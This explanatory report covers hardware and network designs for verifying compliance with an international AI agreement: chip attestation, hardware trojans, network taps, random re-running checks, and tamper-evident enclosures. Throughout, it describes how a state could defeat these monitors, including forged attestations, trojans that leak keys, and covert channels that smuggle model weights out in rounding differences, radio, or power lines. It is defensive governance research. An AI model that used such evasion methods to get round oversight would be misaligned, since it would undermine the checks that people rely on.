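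Chip makers have a commercial reason to refuse government orders to forge reports, because foreign customers might leave if a forgery became public. But a government could also order the company to keep the forgery secret, and a few false reports shown to a single verifier would be hard to expose. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

### The dispute over the H20

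A dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip shows how hard such doubts are to settle. The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over what it called "backdoor safety risks". Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

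The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips and that US experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Neither point is evidence of a backdoor in the H20 itself. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

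NVIDIA's chief security officer answered within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that he used to be a US government cybersecurity official, so his answer may not have reassured Beijing. His post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that NVIDIA's chips contain any of the three and argues that such features would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption device that let the government recover users' keys and turned out to have serious flaws when researchers examined it. The post gives good reasons not to build a backdoor, but it doesn't give Chinese engineers a way to test whether the chips contain one.

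By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been the only motive, since the guidance also helped Chinese chip makers. A year later, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that China was admitting limited numbers of a more powerful NVIDIA chip, but that domestic chips had taken over the market.

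Demand for NVIDIA's chips continued all the same. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found over $3 billion worth of Chinese projects tied to restricted NVIDIA processors, including some that were only planned and some backed by local governments. But buying a chip for its speed requires much less trust than relying on its signature. A buyer who fears a backdoor can keep the chip off the internet, but a verifier has no similar precaution against a false attestation.

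The dispute is also relevant to the proposal for chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Such chips would deliberately include the remote shutdown that the regulator complained about. China might accept this as part of an agreement, but it would surely want a say in who could withhold the licence.

### Changes hidden in the silicon

A chip maker, or the factory that manufactures its designs, could also make malicious changes to the circuits themselves. Engineers call such a change a hardware trojan.

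Some trojans add no circuitry to the chip. Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how each part of a transistor conducts. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), showed that changing the type of dopant in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output at one value without altering the wiring or the shapes of the transistors.

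They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which should produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers. The trojan fixed part of the generator's internal state, leaving only *n* unpredictable bits, and the attacker could choose *n*. If *n* is 32, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of tests for randomness. In a CVM, someone who knew about such a trojan could work out the private key behind the verifier's secure connection, and the attestation would remain valid. Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

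Cankaya is too pessimistic in describing dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) used one to distinguish all four combinations of dopants on a test chip. The difficulty is that the method can require up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a layer of wiring.

Searching a whole chip is harder than examining a suspicious spot. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 test on four chips with more than 1.5 million standard cells in total, the small ready-made circuits that make up a chip's logic. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files, and the others compared the files with microscope images of the chips to find the changes. They found 37 of 40 changes and raised 500 false alarms.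 All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and current AI chips are several generations finer. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms.

Better microscopes may not solve this. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the Bochum images and found five pairs of 28-nanometre cells that look the same but do different things, often giving opposite outputs. They then swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and three in a 65-nanometre design. Each change made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but relied on existing images of the same cells.

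This finding also suggests a defence. Designers can identify such pairs in advance and avoid them, with little increase in size or loss of speed. But that protects only against someone who swaps one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists if the factory can change anything.

Inspectors also have to destroy each chip they examine closely, because they remove its layers one at a time. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could alter only part of a batch, so a few clean samples prove little about the rest. If 100 of the prover's 10,000 GPUs contained a trojan, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 at random for a 95% chance of picking at least one altered GPU. That is 3% of the fleet, and at roughly $30,000 per GPU it would cost $9 million. Two states might well pay this, but only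 if the inspectors could recognise the trojan.

### What nuclear arms control managed to build

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for three decades. An inspector can check whether an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore proposed electronic devices that take the measurement and show only whether the object passed. The warhead's owner worries that the device might leak the data, and the inspector worries that it might pass any object.

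Cankaya writes that this work failed to produce jointly trusted electronics more complex than "extremely minimal" chips, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. One prototype for warhead inspections, from Princeton University, uses the 6502, a processor introduced in 1975, when nobody would have thought to sabotage it for that purpose. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to inspect, while an H100 has 80 billion.

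AI verification is also harder than warhead verification because an AI chip would have to produce trustworthy evidence for years in the prover's building, whereas both sides can watch a warhead detector during the short time they use it. The record does not rule out a jointly trusted chip, but it suggests starting with one closer in complexity to the 6502 than to a GPU.

### Four proposed remedies

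| Remedy | What it can establish | What the states still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | The published circuit has no backdoor that either state could find | The factory built that circuit, and the rest of the chip uses it |
| Comparing scanned chips with the design | The scanned chips match, as far as the microscope can show | The chips that nobody scanned |
| Physically unclonable function | A particular chip produced the signature | The circuit that generates the key, and whoever first recorded the public key |
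| Certificates from both states | The maker did not invent the chip | The chip measures its software honestly |

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the part of a chip that starts first, checks the firmware and protects the keys. OpenTitan chips are already in some Chromebooks, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra for data-centre processors. Both states could study such a block in full because it is small. But Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy that is on the chip but doesn't control it. An open design also doesn't protect against tampering at the factory. Dorschel and colleagues hid their trojan in Ibex, the processor that OpenTitan uses. The circuits that encrypt memory and isolate CVMs are outside the block, and their designs are still closed.

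Inspectors could save a lot of work by scanning only this block. At the Bochum rate, 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, which they could check by hand. They would also have to trace the block's connections to the rest of the chip to rule out a decoy. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design, so the states would also have to search the design for backdoors. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an open research problem.

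A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in each chip, so the maker does not have to put one in. Gloria Z suggests PUFs as a way to avoid trusting whoever created the keys. This works only if the circuit is a real PUF, rather than one that calculates a seemingly random key from a number the maker knows. Someone also has to record the public key of each genuine chip before anyone can recognise its signature. Cankaya accepts PUFs as one layer of defence, but not as the only one.

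**Certificates from several parties.** Inspectors from both states could attend each chip's first start and sign a certificate for its public key. The verifier would then reject any chip that only the maker had certified. The states could also change the factory secret so that a copy of the original would be useless. Caliptra allows an owner to add random data after manufacture and derive a new identity from the result. If each state secretly supplied half of that data, neither could calculate the new key without the other, even with the maker's help. But a trojan that leaked the finished key would defeat both measures.

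PUFs and joint certificates therefore depend on the chip's circuits doing what its maker claims. Only inspection can check this, and it works worst on the most advanced chips. Two rivals might be able to trust a small security chip with an open design and large features, but a GPU that both could trust seems much further away. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop pursuing such a GPU and look for designs that need no jointly trusted chip.

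### How long the signatures will last

Even if the chip maker is honest, an attestation can be forged if its signature scheme is broken. AMD and NVIDIA sign their reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, using 384-bit keys. Intel uses ECDSA with 256-bit keys, and AMD's root certificates use the older RSA scheme. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge signatures in all of these schemes, so governments are moving to new standards such as ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme.

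Replacing a cryptographic scheme is easy in most software but can be impossible in a chip. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, distinguishes checking firmware from signing attestations. To check its firmware at startup, a chip needs only the maker's public key, which is not secret but must be impossible to overwrite. To sign attestations, the chip needs its own private key.

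The private key may be replaceable. In principle, new firmware could derive a key for a different signature scheme from the same burned-in secret, and the maker could certify it. The startup check is a bigger problem because its code is often in permanent memory. Baker and colleagues note that nobody can update such code electronically, and cite flaws in Apple's chips that could not be patched for this reason. If the signature scheme used in that check failed, an attacker could load false firmware and obtain any new attestation key. The prover would then have to replace the chip.

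The new schemes could also fail. The US standards agency NIST issued ML-DSA in August 2024, so cryptographers have had far less time to look for weaknesses in it than in RSA or ECDSA, which date from the 1970s and 1990s. If someone found a serious weakness, chips that rely on ML-DSA for their startup check might need replacing too.

A state that found a weakness in any of these schemes might keep it secret and use it to forge attestations. The lack of a published attack therefore does not prove that the signatures are safe.

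The two states would face different deadlines if a cryptographic scheme failed. A signature has to resist forgery only until the verifier has received the report and logged the date, so a later break would not discredit reports already logged. Encryption has to last as long as the secret matters, because a verifier that records the prover's encrypted traffic today could read it years later if someone breaks the key exchange. The prover therefore has reason to want new encryption before the agreement starts, while the verifier should insist on chips whose startup check can use a second, unrelated signature scheme.

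## Can verification work without trusting the AI chip?

If a verifier cannot trust an AI chip's reports about its own work, it could monitor the cables connected to the chip instead. Prompts, replies, training data and finished models all travel over those cables, and a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, is far simpler than a GPU. Taps are also familiar technology, and Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic.

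Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developing a separate device might take only several months of focused work, whereas a new on-chip feature would take years and might need cooperation from NVIDIA or Huawei. The device doesn't require the most advanced factories, so the two states could jointly supervise production at an older one. They could also add the device to existing servers and, if someone found a flaw, replace it without replacing the GPUs.

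### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's 2026 design separates recording from checking. Suppose the prover divides its 10,000 GPUs into groups of a few hundred, and all data entering or leaving a group passes through a tap that the verifier supplied. When a user sends a prompt, the tap hashes it along with whatever else is crossing the cable, does the same with the reply, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The tap's circuits can stay simple because it doesn't have to tell a conversation from a software update. The prover stores the data, with a list of what each stretch of hashes covers. Once the verifier has the hashes, the prover can't alter the data unnoticed.

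The prover will worry that the verifier's tap, which reads its traffic, might send out more than hashes. A fibre splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recalculates the hashes and checks that they match. The timing or wavelength of the tap's light could still carry a hidden message, so the prover's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on with a new laser, on its own schedule. The prover could use this equipment to tamper with the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap.

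Each state relies on its own electronics and checks the output of the other state's electronics. The only parts both must trust are the splitters, the one-way optical links and the enclosures. These contain no digital logic, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope, or swap them at short notice and take the old ones to a laboratory.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a tap in more detail. Network messages contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and the prover could use them to smuggle data out. The device overwrites them with random numbers, but whoever chose the random numbers could hide data in the same way. Each state therefore supplies a number, and the device combines the two by writing a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Both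 states commit to their numbers before either reveals one, so neither can choose its number to steer the result.

Hashes of very short texts are a risk to the prover, because the verifier can hash every likely phrase and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Each hash should therefore cover more text, such as ten tokens or a hundred network messages.

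Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that the service wraps every token in a 200-byte message, which is very wasteful. The prover's 10,000 GPUs would then send out 126 petabytes a year, enough to fill 4,500 hard drives costing about €2.25 million in total. That is less than 1% of what the GPUs cost, though it excludes servers and spare copies.

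### Checking a random sample

The checking takes place in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. It contains at least three small sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They should come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so that a single flaw does not affect them all. Together they form a trusted cluster, which could be as small as three server racks. A check has five steps:

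1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, plus the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Each party's computers hash the data and compare the result with the hashes the verifier already holds.
4. They re-run the work, for example by giving the approved model the same prompt, and check that the reply is identical. They also test whether the work complied with the agreement.
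5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room through splitters that show both states the same signal.

The prover fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash. A re-run that gives a different reply triggers an investigation, since the cause could be cheating or a fault. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two states investigate. Either side can therefore block a verdict, but neither can forge one alone. A blocked verdict can still leak one bit to the verifier, so the states would have to agree on how many of these failures to tolerate.

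Re-running a large model requires fast AI servers, which are too complex for a state to trust fully even if it bought them itself. Cankaya proposes doing the comparison on a small, simple computer. This computer sends the fast server the prompt but not the reply that the prover claims to have served, so a hacked server cannot copy that reply. But the prover supplies the inputs and might try to hide the reply in them.

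The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, each random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of hitting an honest record. The chance that *n* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of records false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
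|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a million GPUs need no more checks than 10,000 GPUs do. But the formula holds only if every check of a false record exposes it. If checks miss half of the false records they examine, 300 checks find a 1% violation only 78% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 for 95%.

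The fraction *f* is also a share of records, which may differ greatly from the share of computing. In the example, the 100 GPUs that secretly train a model do 1% of the computing, but they exchange data mostly with each other and may send almost nothing past the tap until the model is finished. If they produced one record in a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding one of their records. The verifier should therefore also sample GPU-hours by choosing a GPU and an hour at random and asking the prover to account for them, although this has the same difficulties as compute accounting.

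Cankaya would replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs if they took little enough computation. Even with zkLLM, a system from 2024, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. FlashProve should reduce the computation these proofs need.

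### Getting exactly the same answer twice

Re-running works best if the second run gives exactly the same result as the first. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the answer. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001. A language model does billions of such additions for each token, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which word it outputs.

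If the checkers tolerate small differences, the prover can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way, or 2 megabits per second across its 10,000 GPUs at full load. At that rate, it could send out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in ordinary-looking replies in about 46 days. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining after their device filters the traffic.

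The type of GPU, the software version, the way the prover splits the model across GPUs, and the number of requests the GPU processes together determine the order of the additions. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during serving, and recording it takes a single number. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that two widely used serving programs give repeatable results when the checker has this information, without the special settings that slow them down. This requires the serving software to avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

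The verifier does not need the same GPU as the prover and can re-run the prover's work on processors from a supplier it trusts. Cankaya wrote software that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit and demonstrated it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For the exponential function, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU.

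These results make exact re-running look much more feasible than it did a few years ago, but they do not establish whether it is feasible for the largest models. Cankaya did not optimise the imitation for speed, and a prover with Huawei chips would need an equivalent for those chips. Cankaya and colleagues also note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes its large V4 model repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

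Another approach is to compute with whole numbers, as FlashProve and Sable do, so that the order of addition does not affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model produced identical outputs on ARM and x86 processors, which have different instruction sets. The speed gains it reports are relative to its own slow reference version, so they do not show that the method is fast enough for a large service.

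### Neutral ground, or a guard beside every chip

The Oxford proposal by Harack and colleagues also combines hashes with later checks, but the checks happen outside the prover's data centre. That data centre produces the hashes, using either confidential computing or special network hardware. The prover then sends the encrypted data to a second data centre that both states inspect and guard, ideally in a neutral country. Programs there test the data and release only the result.

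A verifier would probably find this more convincing, because the prover does not own the building. But the prover takes on more risk, because its confidential data goes abroad and the host country could seize the site. In Cankaya's design, no confidential data leaves the prover's premises, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory. They also allow for human assessors when the programs find something ambiguous. An assessor would see part of the data and report a single bit, compliant or not. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit is unworkable in most situations.

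The neutral centre still requires trust in a chip, because its computers rely on confidential computing to keep each side's data from the other. But joint guards make it hard for either state to attach an interposer. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, although the site would face security problems with "no publicly-known robust solutions".

A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require new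 hardware around the chip.

A FlexHEG can monitor more than a tap at the edge of a group can, including traffic between GPUs. But both states would have to trust its processor, a requirement that Cankaya's design avoids. The FlexHEG's enclosure would also have to withstand tampering by a prover that can practise on spare copies for years.

| Design | What both states must trust | Readiness | Cost | Weakest point |
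|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip confidential computing | The chip maker, its keys and the chip's circuits | On sale | 1.5–3% slower serving in the best tests, 11–24% longer training | An owner with cheap equipment can forge the evidence |
| Cankaya's taps and isolated room | Splitters, one-way links, enclosures and joint guarding | Most parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally 1% | Work whose results bypass the taps |
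| Oxford's neutral data centre | The site, its guards and the computers inside | Construction could start, but security is unsolved | A new high-security building, plus monitoring at the prover's site | Both sides' secrets in one place |
| FlexHEG | The added processor and its enclosure | Under two years of development for one version | A secure device for each chip or group of chips | The enclosure, if the prover learns to open it |

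### What the taps could miss

Taps at the edge of a group of GPUs suit a service that answers users, because a few hundred GPUs can hold the whole model and send out little besides text. A large training run, however, spreads over many groups that constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. The prover's users generate at most about 4 gigabytes of traffic per second. The cluster's internal network can carry 500,000 gigabytes per second, about 125,000 times as much, if each of the prover's 10,000 GPUs has a network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

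The prover could not store all the traffic inside a cluster. The verifier could instead monitor only what enters and leaves the cluster, or record the internal traffic at random moments. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that some of the optical equipment inside clusters would need replacing before taps could be fitted, although the industry is already moving to a suitable type. Cankaya lists as an open question whether passive splitters work at the speeds of the newest links.

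Restricting the internal traffic could also prevent some violations instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text replies but not the constant corrections needed to train efficiently with other groups. This limit would not stop the prover from training a smaller model within one group.

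Workloads that bypass the taps are a more fundamental problem. The prover could run a secret model inside a monitored group and send the results out by radio or over the power lines, or have a technician carry out a disk. Blocking such hidden channels completely is unrealistic, so Cankaya aims to limit them to below a kilobit per second by filtering the power lines and drowning out radio signals with noise. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The prover could still use a secret model to produce short, valuable answers, such as military plans.

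AI agents that use the internet add another channel. Harack and colleagues warn that outside tools let a model send data out and bring data in, and that this may be impossible to verify fully. Cankaya's room could replay the web pages that an agent received, since the tap recorded them. But a website secretly run by the prover's intelligence service could still collect any data in the agent's requests.

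Cankaya suggests adding a memory test like the one by Monfared and colleagues. Filling a whole group's working memory with random data would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take several hours, so the test would be more of an occasional wipe than a continuous check. A server that keeps the data in its own memory can answer within about 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no experiment showing that a device on the network can detect this difference.

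The guarding would be intrusive. Someone would have to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, check the cabling, and measure radio and sound. The strictest measures apply to the isolated room, where the verifier's computers process the prover's weights and its customers' data. A leak of a few bits from that room could matter, while the rest of the data centre can tolerate a slow leak. Prover and verifier would probably agree more easily on three racks behind several locked doors than on foreign guards throughout a building, but Cankaya's design needs both the locked room and some guarding of the wider building.

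No one has tested such a system as a whole. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their device in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have filtered traffic at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed network switch, but a treaty would probably need simpler circuits that nobody could reprogram, which do not exist yet. A small demonstration would be cheap, because it needs only one AI server, one tap and one checking server. Until such tests take place, the lack of demonstrated attacks is very weak evidence that these designs are secure. Many flaws in confidential computing are known partly because people can buy it and try to break it.

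### Where confidential computing still helps

Baker and colleagues treat security features on the chip as one of six largely separate layers of verification, alongside network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the chip has the most direct access to its own computation. In the example, software in a CVM could log the exchanges between GPUs that the taps cannot record. A prover that forged this log would have to make it match the hashes the verifier received from its taps.

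Confidential computing would also fix a weakness in Cankaya's design, which requires the prover to store its users' conversations in a form it can read. If the approved software ran in a CVM, it could encrypt each record so that only the computers in the isolated room could decrypt it. The tap would then hash encrypted data, which Cankaya and colleagues allow provided that someone keeps the keys for later checks. A prover that broke into the CVM could read the conversations, but if it altered the records of what it had sent, they would no longer match the hashes.

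Confidential computing is most useful in a trusted cluster, where both states guard the room and neither could easily carry out the cheap attacks described earlier. It gives the prover's weights a second barrier if someone hacks one of the checking computers. The chip maker remains a risk, but a much smaller one if every cable leaving the room is monitored.

A verifier could also use attestations to target its checks, by checking servers more often when they fail to provide a valid one. It should still choose a large share of its checks at random, because a prover that could forge attestations would forge them on the servers it was using to cheat, and a verifier that relied on attestations would then check those servers less often.

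## What research would close the gap?

Several weaknesses of confidential computing have plausible remedies, but nobody has built them at the scale of an AI data centre. Baker and colleagues list six challenges in making an AI chip's security features trustworthy. The first two in the table describe how the industry has worked so far, and the other four would remain even if every chip maker took more care.

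| Challenge | What makes it hard | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with little money have broken leading companies' security features, though the iPhone shows that a company can improve | Attacks by outside experts, repeated after each fix |
| Weak security practices | Chip makers rarely hire leading security laboratories, and leading AI chips lack dedicated security modules | Funded attacks and separate modules |
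| Speed competes with security | Protection can slow a chip or delay its release | Cheaper memory protection |
| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may distrust the designer and the factory | Open designs and ways to compare a chip with its design |
| Untrusted surroundings | The prover may control the building and the server's software | Fresh memory and better enclosures |
| Lack of adaptability | Nobody can patch a finished circuit | Small security parts that owners can replace |

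### Memory that rejects old data

The interposer attacks succeeded because server CPUs accept old data from memory and because repeated data looks the same on the wires. Intel's original SGX prevented both with a tree of counters, but the tree gets deeper as memory grows. If each part of the tree covers eight parts below it, and each block of memory holds 64 bytes, then

number of levels ≈ log<sub>8</sub>(memory size ÷ 64 bytes)

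The tree has 7 levels for the 128 megabytes that SGX first protected and 13 for 28 terabytes, the memory of a large rack. Each level can add a memory access to every read or write (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, *Toleo*, 2024). Keeping the top of the tree inside the processor reduces the maximum for 28 terabytes to 10 added accesses.

Toleo replaces the tree with a small trusted memory device that stores only version numbers. The device's memory and logic share one sealed package, so there are no exposed wires between them where an interposer could attach, and the device encrypts its link to the CPU. The data stays in ordinary memory. On each write, the CPU gives the block a new version number and uses it to encrypt the block and compute a check value. On each read, it fetches the current version number and recalculates the check value. If memory returns old data, the check values don't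 match, and the CPU destroys the protected programs and their data and shuts down.

Neighbouring blocks usually have similar version numbers, so the numbers are easy to compress. A 168-gigabyte device can therefore protect 28 terabytes, for which SGX's version numbers would take up about 3 terabytes. Dong and colleagues simulated the slowdown for programs including databases, genome analysis and a language model.

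| Protection | Average slowdown compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Encryption and integrity | 18% |
| Encryption, integrity and freshness (Toleo) | 19–20% for most programs, but 11 percentage points more than without freshness for one database |
| All data in sealed memory packages | 29%, but this also hides memory addresses and timing |

Integrity protection causes most of the overhead, because the CPU has to fetch a check value for the data it reads. Intel (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which TDX's optional integrity mode uses. The check value is only 28 or 29 bits long and replaces some error-correcting codes, so fetching it needs no extra bandwidth, but the server can tolerate fewer memory errors. A random alteration would pass a 28-bit check about once in 268 million attempts, but a replayed block always passes.

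It is hard to say how much a fresh-memory AI server would slow down. Wang, Zilberman and colleagues put the average overhead of AMD's SEV-SNP at 24.5%, and SEV-SNP has no freshness protection. But GPUs do most of the computation in an AI server and use their own memory, so the server would probably slow down much less. The amount of trusted memory needed also seems modest. Toleo needed an average of 4.27 gigabytes per terabyte of ordinary memory, so a server with 2 terabytes would need about 8.5 gigabytes.

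The delay is a bigger problem, because this design requires a new CPU. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced server memory with freshness, which prevents someone from replaying old memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX and add post-quantum cryptography and trusted connections to devices. Neither addition would stop replay. Newer encryption doesn't necessarily help either. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) notes that AES-GCM, which some DDR5 modules and the emerging CXL memory standard use, also gives up some protection for speed.

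Software can provide partial protection in the meantime. Programmers can mix a new random value into sensitive data at every write. Intel says this makes repeated data harder to recognise but takes more storage. A prover could also restore an old copy of a disk, and *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) extends a widely used filesystem to detect both alterations and old versions. Neither method protects the tables in memory that DDRop corrupted. A chip maker might protect those tables first, since they take up at most about 4 gigabytes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory, but the CVM's own data would remain open to replay.

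A successful prototype would have to withstand the four published interposer attacks while running a real AI workload. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the designs for their interposer, so any competent laboratory could run part of the test. The CPU should stop the first time it reads memory where a write was discarded or replayed, and writing the same data twice should never produce the same ciphertext. The test should then continue with new attacks, because designers can easily prepare for the known ones.

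### A separate security module, and proofs about it

An attestation currently depends on many parts of the chip that also do other work. A hardware security module (HSM), a part reserved for security, could store the keys, check the firmware and sign the measurements. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor with broader duties. Experts in six of the interviews by Baker and colleagues said that HSMs would improve security.

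A separate security module is not enough on its own. AMD already has a separate security processor, but researchers defeated it by changing how its messages travelled through the rest of the chip. A better module would have its own memory for the most important records, or a connection that no other part of the chip could redirect. Hardware security modules (HSMs) also have a poor record. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had got hold of an HSM, they had broken its guarantees.

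Designers also disagree about whether to use one security module or many. Ansari compares designs for chips that limit how much computing their owner can do. One spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would occupy less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single barrier protects them all. Another puts one security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. A cheaper option reuses the GPU's existing performance counters, which Ansari considers the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed them for debugging.

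A small module would also be easier to verify formally. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose original proof took around 20 person-years. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs should greatly reduce this work, though people still have to decide what to prove.

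Formal verification has covered only parts of current products. Researchers have proved security properties of an early version of the firmware that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines (CVMs). NVIDIA writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language that lets programmers prove that their code is free of certain errors. The formal analysis that found relay attacks in attested TLS examined a model of the protocol, not the code that products run. No chip maker appears to have published a proof that covers everything from starting a CVM to signing its measurement.

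A correct proof can rest on a false assumption. Suppose AMD had proved that its security processor fills in the memory-ownership table correctly, assuming that the processor's messages reach memory. The proof would have remained valid while XCA diverted those messages to a graphics card. A useful proof would therefore have to include the network around the module, or show that the module is safe whatever the network does. Even that proof would not apply if the factory built a different circuit.

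For this project to succeed, both states should be able to check the proof on their own computers and read a complete list of its assumptions. Their experts would then be given control of everything outside the module, including the hypervisor, the startup firmware and the attached devices. If they tried for a year and could not get a signature on a false measurement, the verifier would have much better evidence than it has for any current AI server.

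### Enclosures that reveal or resist tampering

Even with better memory, the prover could still open its servers, and current servers don't reliably record when this happens. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, and a tamper-responding one also erases its keys.

The strictest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires a device to detect attempts to break in from any direction and immediately erase its keys. Some of the modules that banks use to store their keys meet this level. A typical design wraps the electronics in a fine conductive mesh, so that drilling breaks a circuit, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

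A certificate covers less than a buyer might assume. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM module whose hardware had the strictest certification. They used flaws in its software and didn't need to open it. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high certification.

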